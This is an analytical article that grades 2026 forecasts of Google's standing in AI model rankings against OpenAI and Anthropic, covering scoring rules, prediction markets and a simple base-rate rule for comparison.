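SemiAnalysis was also roughly right about Google's position in August, when Google's best public model was almost nine months behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. But it wrongly assumed that the gap would last. In April, less than four months before the article, Gemini 3.1 Pro had shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Huxiu notes.

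Dylan Patel, one of the article's four authors, apologised publicly after Carbon came out. On November 20, SemiAnalysis posted a joke "apology form" addressed to Hassabis. In it, the firm removed one word from the article's headline, changing "Gemini is cooked" (finished) to "Gemini cooked" (did something impressive). A DeepMind researcher thanked the firm for the motivation and admitted that some of the problems had been real.

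### Why zero is such an expensive forecast

Two common formulas score a forecast once the result is known, and in both a lower score is better:

- The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not.
- The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened.

| Probability given to an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
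|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score for its forecast can be no worse than 1, so it barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of zero. The logarithmic score has no such limit, and gets worse by 2.3 each time the forecaster divides the probability by ten. A forecaster who said zero about something that then happened has an infinitely bad average, however good the other forecasts were.

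This is harsh, but it matches what a probability of zero means. A person who believed the probability was zero would bet everything they owned against Google at any odds. They could also never change their mind, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero.

Kan and colleagues probably did not mean it literally, since they also wrote that the odds were "basically zero". If they meant 1%, their logarithmic score on the Artificial Analysis test is 4.6, which is bad but finite. Musk was more careful in 2018. He gave OpenAI no chance unless it changed dramatically, and it later did so with Microsoft's money.

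FutureSearch was almost as pessimistic about Google in August. It estimated that Google was about 12 months behind the frontier, but gave a 72% chance that Gemini 4 would rank among the top five on the Artificial Analysis index before 2028. Carbon reached the top five within three months, so FutureSearch's Brier score on that question is 0.08.

### FutureSearch's two misses

FutureSearch did much worse on dates. On June 18 it forecast that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro to the public around July 1, with an 80% interval (a range that should contain the true date four times in five) from June 23 to August 6. Google had not released the model by August 6. In August, FutureSearch forecast that Gemini 4 would become generally available around June 15, 2027, with an interval starting on March 15. Google released Argon to the public on October 13, 2026, eight months before the median forecast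 and five months before the interval started.

The June forecast started from Pichai's promise that the model would arrive "next month" and added a few weeks, because Google's public releases had usually followed its announcements by about that long. That method works if the model is finished and only the launch remains. But according to a Bloomberg report cited in FutureSearch's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro was not good enough at coding, and a refresh of its training data in late June made it worse. The forecast noted that Google often announces products long before it ships them, but its interval left little room for such a delay.

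In August, FutureSearch applied that lesson to Gemini 4 and overcorrected. It assumed that pretraining had started in late July and would take at least 100 days. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a finished one, would take months more, and a government review would add 30 days. If post-training took two months, the model would be ready at the end of January 2027 even without delays. FutureSearch also expected delays because, for Google, "slippage is the central case rather than the tail".

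Google gave Argon to its first outside partners only 70 days after Pichai's announcement, and its own staff had been using the model for weeks by then. Pretraining may have begun well before Pichai mentioned it, or Google may have started post-training on an unfinished version. FutureSearch considered the second possibility and reran its forecast, but the median barely changed.

The errors were in opposite directions because the author judged both models by how Google usually handles schedules. The quality of each model mattered more, but outsiders could not see it. Gemini 3.5 Pro was worse than Google's announcements suggested, and Gemini 4 was in better shape than its predecessor's delays suggested.

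Tying forecasts to model names also caused problems. On August 7, FutureSearch gave Gemini 3.5 Pro a new release interval, from August 16 to December 15. Google apparently dropped that model, so the new forecast will almost certainly fail too. If the question had been when Google would next release a large model to the public, the answer, October 13, would have fallen well inside the interval. FutureSearch's forecasts of Gemini 3.5 Pro's scores and price may never be graded.

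If FutureSearch's 80% intervals were reliable and the two dates were independent, it would miss both only 4% of the time. It was also slow to revise its forecasts after the second miss. On October 16, three days after Argon's release, it still expected a Gemini model to take first place on the Artificial Analysis index around November 2027, about the same as its August forecast. Carbon took first place 12 days later. People in the industry, whom FutureSearch had thought too optimistic, mostly expected Gemini 4 in November or December 2026, so their predictions were only a month or two too late.

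FutureSearch deserves credit for publishing numerical forecasts, grading them and leaving its old reasoning online. Most commentators on the two labs do none of this, which makes their mistakes harder to learn from.

### When Google had lost, and when it had won

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold off open-source AI. Many people already thought Google had lost to OpenAI. But that August, SemiAnalysis argued that Google's enormous supply of chips would soon let Gemini surpass GPT-4.

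None of these predictions was very accurate. Every model to lead Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none was open. Google first took the lead in March 2025, more than a year and a half after SemiAnalysis's optimistic article. SemiAnalysis had identified an important advantage but expected it to take effect much sooner than it did.

By late 2025, opinion had turned in Google's favor. In *Maybe Google Does Win It All*, Brown wondered whether to give up ChatGPT for Gemini 3. On November 28, *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) called Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 Opus the two best models in the world. A week later, Oreskovic described Google as "on the ascent, hoping to turn OpenAI into MySpace". OpenAI retook the lead within another week.

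It would be unfair to count these as failed forecasts, because Brown wrote "maybe" and Patel and colleagues were describing the models of that month. Still, in just over eight months SemiAnalysis went from calling Google's model one of the two best in the world to giving Google no chance. Google's position in the rankings changed a great deal in that time, although its owner, chips and culture changed little.

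FutureSearch's January 2026 prediction that Anthropic would be the top lab of the year has held up better. It looked wrong for five months, because OpenAI led Epoch AI's index until June. Then Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic what ProPakistani reported was its first lead since 2024. Anthropic set a record in November, and the two labs are now roughly tied.

### What prediction markets got right

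In a prediction market, a "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 15 cents means traders put the probability at roughly 15%.

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction market sites, runs markets on which company has the best AI model. It has usually decided the winner by the top score on LMArena's text leaderboard at a fixed time, so traders are betting on which model's answers users will prefer at that time. A lab can lead that leaderboard without leading Epoch AI's index, so the market prices are only partial evidence of which lab is ahead.

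Around mid-June, traders in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gave Anthropic 67%, Google 15% and OpenAI 11%. When the market closes at the end of December, the forecast's logarithmic score (lower is better) will be 0.4 if Anthropic wins, 1.9 if Google does and 2.2 if OpenAI does. Traders had bet less than $12,000 in total, and only $726 on Google, so one person could have moved the prices.

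A market on whether Google would have the best AI model at the end of February 2026 resolved to No. Traders listed on Accrue's *Will Google have the best AI model at the end of February* had bought Yes shares at average prices from under 1 cent to 34 cents. A 34% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.12, and a 4% forecast would get less than 0.002. The market's record therefore depends heavily on which day's price is scored, because forecasting is much easier close to the deadline.

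Prediction market traders repeatedly expected Gemini 3.5 Pro too early. FutureSearch (2026) found that they had put high probabilities on a release in June, by July 31, by August 7 and then by the end of August. Google did not release the model by any of these dates. Some of the markets would have accepted a different Gemini Pro model, but Google did not release one of those in time either.

Gemini 3 had been easier to predict. Shortly before the launch, the crowd's estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was November 22 (mrbenmoore, 2025, *When will Google first release Gemini 3.0?*). Google released the model on November 18. The press was already calling the release imminent when the crowd made this estimate, so forecasters had to predict little more than a launch date.

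Employees who know a release date can also bet on it. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on a new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in one week, and that companies were trying to stop staff from trading on confidential information. Such trading is unfair to everyone else, but it can make prices more accurate in the last days before a launch. It helps much less when the company does not know whether its model will be good enough.

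### A simple rule to beat

A forecaster's predictions are informative only if they are more accurate than a simple rule that requires no knowledge of AI, such as assuming that whoever leads now will still lead in six months.

One test uses the dated record of leads on Epoch AI's index, from GPT-4 onward. It takes the leader on the first day of each month from April 2023 and checks which lab led later, up to November 2026. A tie goes to the lab that reached the score first, and a lab that lost the lead but regained it by the later date counts as still leading.

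| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| The leader will lead in one month | 33 of 43 (77%) |
| The leader will lead in three months | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| The leader will lead in six months | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| OpenAI will lead in six months, whoever leads now | 28 of 38 (74%) |

The six-month rule was right in 23 of 38 cases, or 61%. A forecaster who gave it a 61% chance of being right each time would have had a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for someone who always said 50%. The rule was right in 22 of the 31 cases when OpenAI led, but in only one of the seven when Google or Anthropic did.

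Always choosing OpenAI would have worked better, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2023. OpenAI repeatedly lost the lead and regained it, so for predictions six months ahead, a lab's record of regaining the lead was a better guide than the latest ranking.

The six-month periods overlap, so these percentages are less precise than they look. The rule would have been right three times out of seven if checked only every April and October, but all seven times if checked only every May and November, because OpenAI happened to be first on all those dates.

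The record also changes as new results shift old scores. An earlier set of scores from Epoch AI had Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead in the summer of 2024, but the current record has Anthropic ahead then. If Google did lead that summer, the six-month rule's correct predictions fall from 23 to 20, or 53%.

An equally crude calculation would have done better than the experts in August 2026. By then Google had taken first place on Epoch AI's index twice in 41 months, or about once every 20 months. If such events arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t months is:

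1 − e^(−t/20.4)

This gives about a 12% chance within 12 weeks (the time Carbon actually took), 27% by February 20, 2027, and 44% within a year. SemiAnalysis had put the chance at zero. FutureSearch had given a 10% chance that a Gemini model would top the Artificial Analysis index by February 20.

The comparison slightly favors the crude rule. The rule uses Google's history on one index to predict an event on another, and it ignores how far behind Google was that summer, which should have lowered the estimate. On Epoch AI's index, Google has still not regained first place. But a forecaster who started at 27% and halved it because Google was so far behind would have done better than either published forecast.

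### Which signs were worth watching

Recent scores were a good way to predict the leader over the next few weeks, since the leader usually stayed in front for at least a month, but they were little use beyond about three months. SemiAnalysis correctly noted that Gemini ranked eighth or ninth, but the ranking could not include a model that Google was still training.

Delays were evidence about the delayed model. When Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June date, the most likely explanation was that it was not good enough, and a forecaster should have sharply lowered the odds of a strong release that summer. FutureSearch was wrong to treat the same delay as evidence about Gemini 4.

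Google could also fix the cause of the delay. Melvin Johnson, then head of post-training for Gemini, told a conference in November that about 100,000 Google employees used its coding tool, Antigravity, every day. According to APPSO, his team had them compare candidate models on their own work without knowing which was which, then turned the models' failures into new training tasks. In August, outsiders knew that Google was weak at coding, but they had no good way to see how quickly it was improving.

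A forecaster who ignored the August departures would have made a better prediction for the autumn. The people who left had already done much of their work on Gemini 4, and Frantzen's study of staff moves had found no sign that labs release weaker models after losing senior people. The departures may still affect later models.

Total compute was a poor guide to timing. It made SemiAnalysis too optimistic about Google in 2023, and Google's chip sales helped make the firm too pessimistic three years later. The amount of compute Google was putting into its next model would have been a more useful measure. Pichai publicly gave a rough indication of it in July, two weeks before either forecast.

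A large training run shows that a lab is making a serious attempt, but the attempt may still fail. Google had trained several candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, for example, and none was good enough to release. In August 2026, such a run was reason enough to give Google a real chance of returning to the top, but not to predict that it would.
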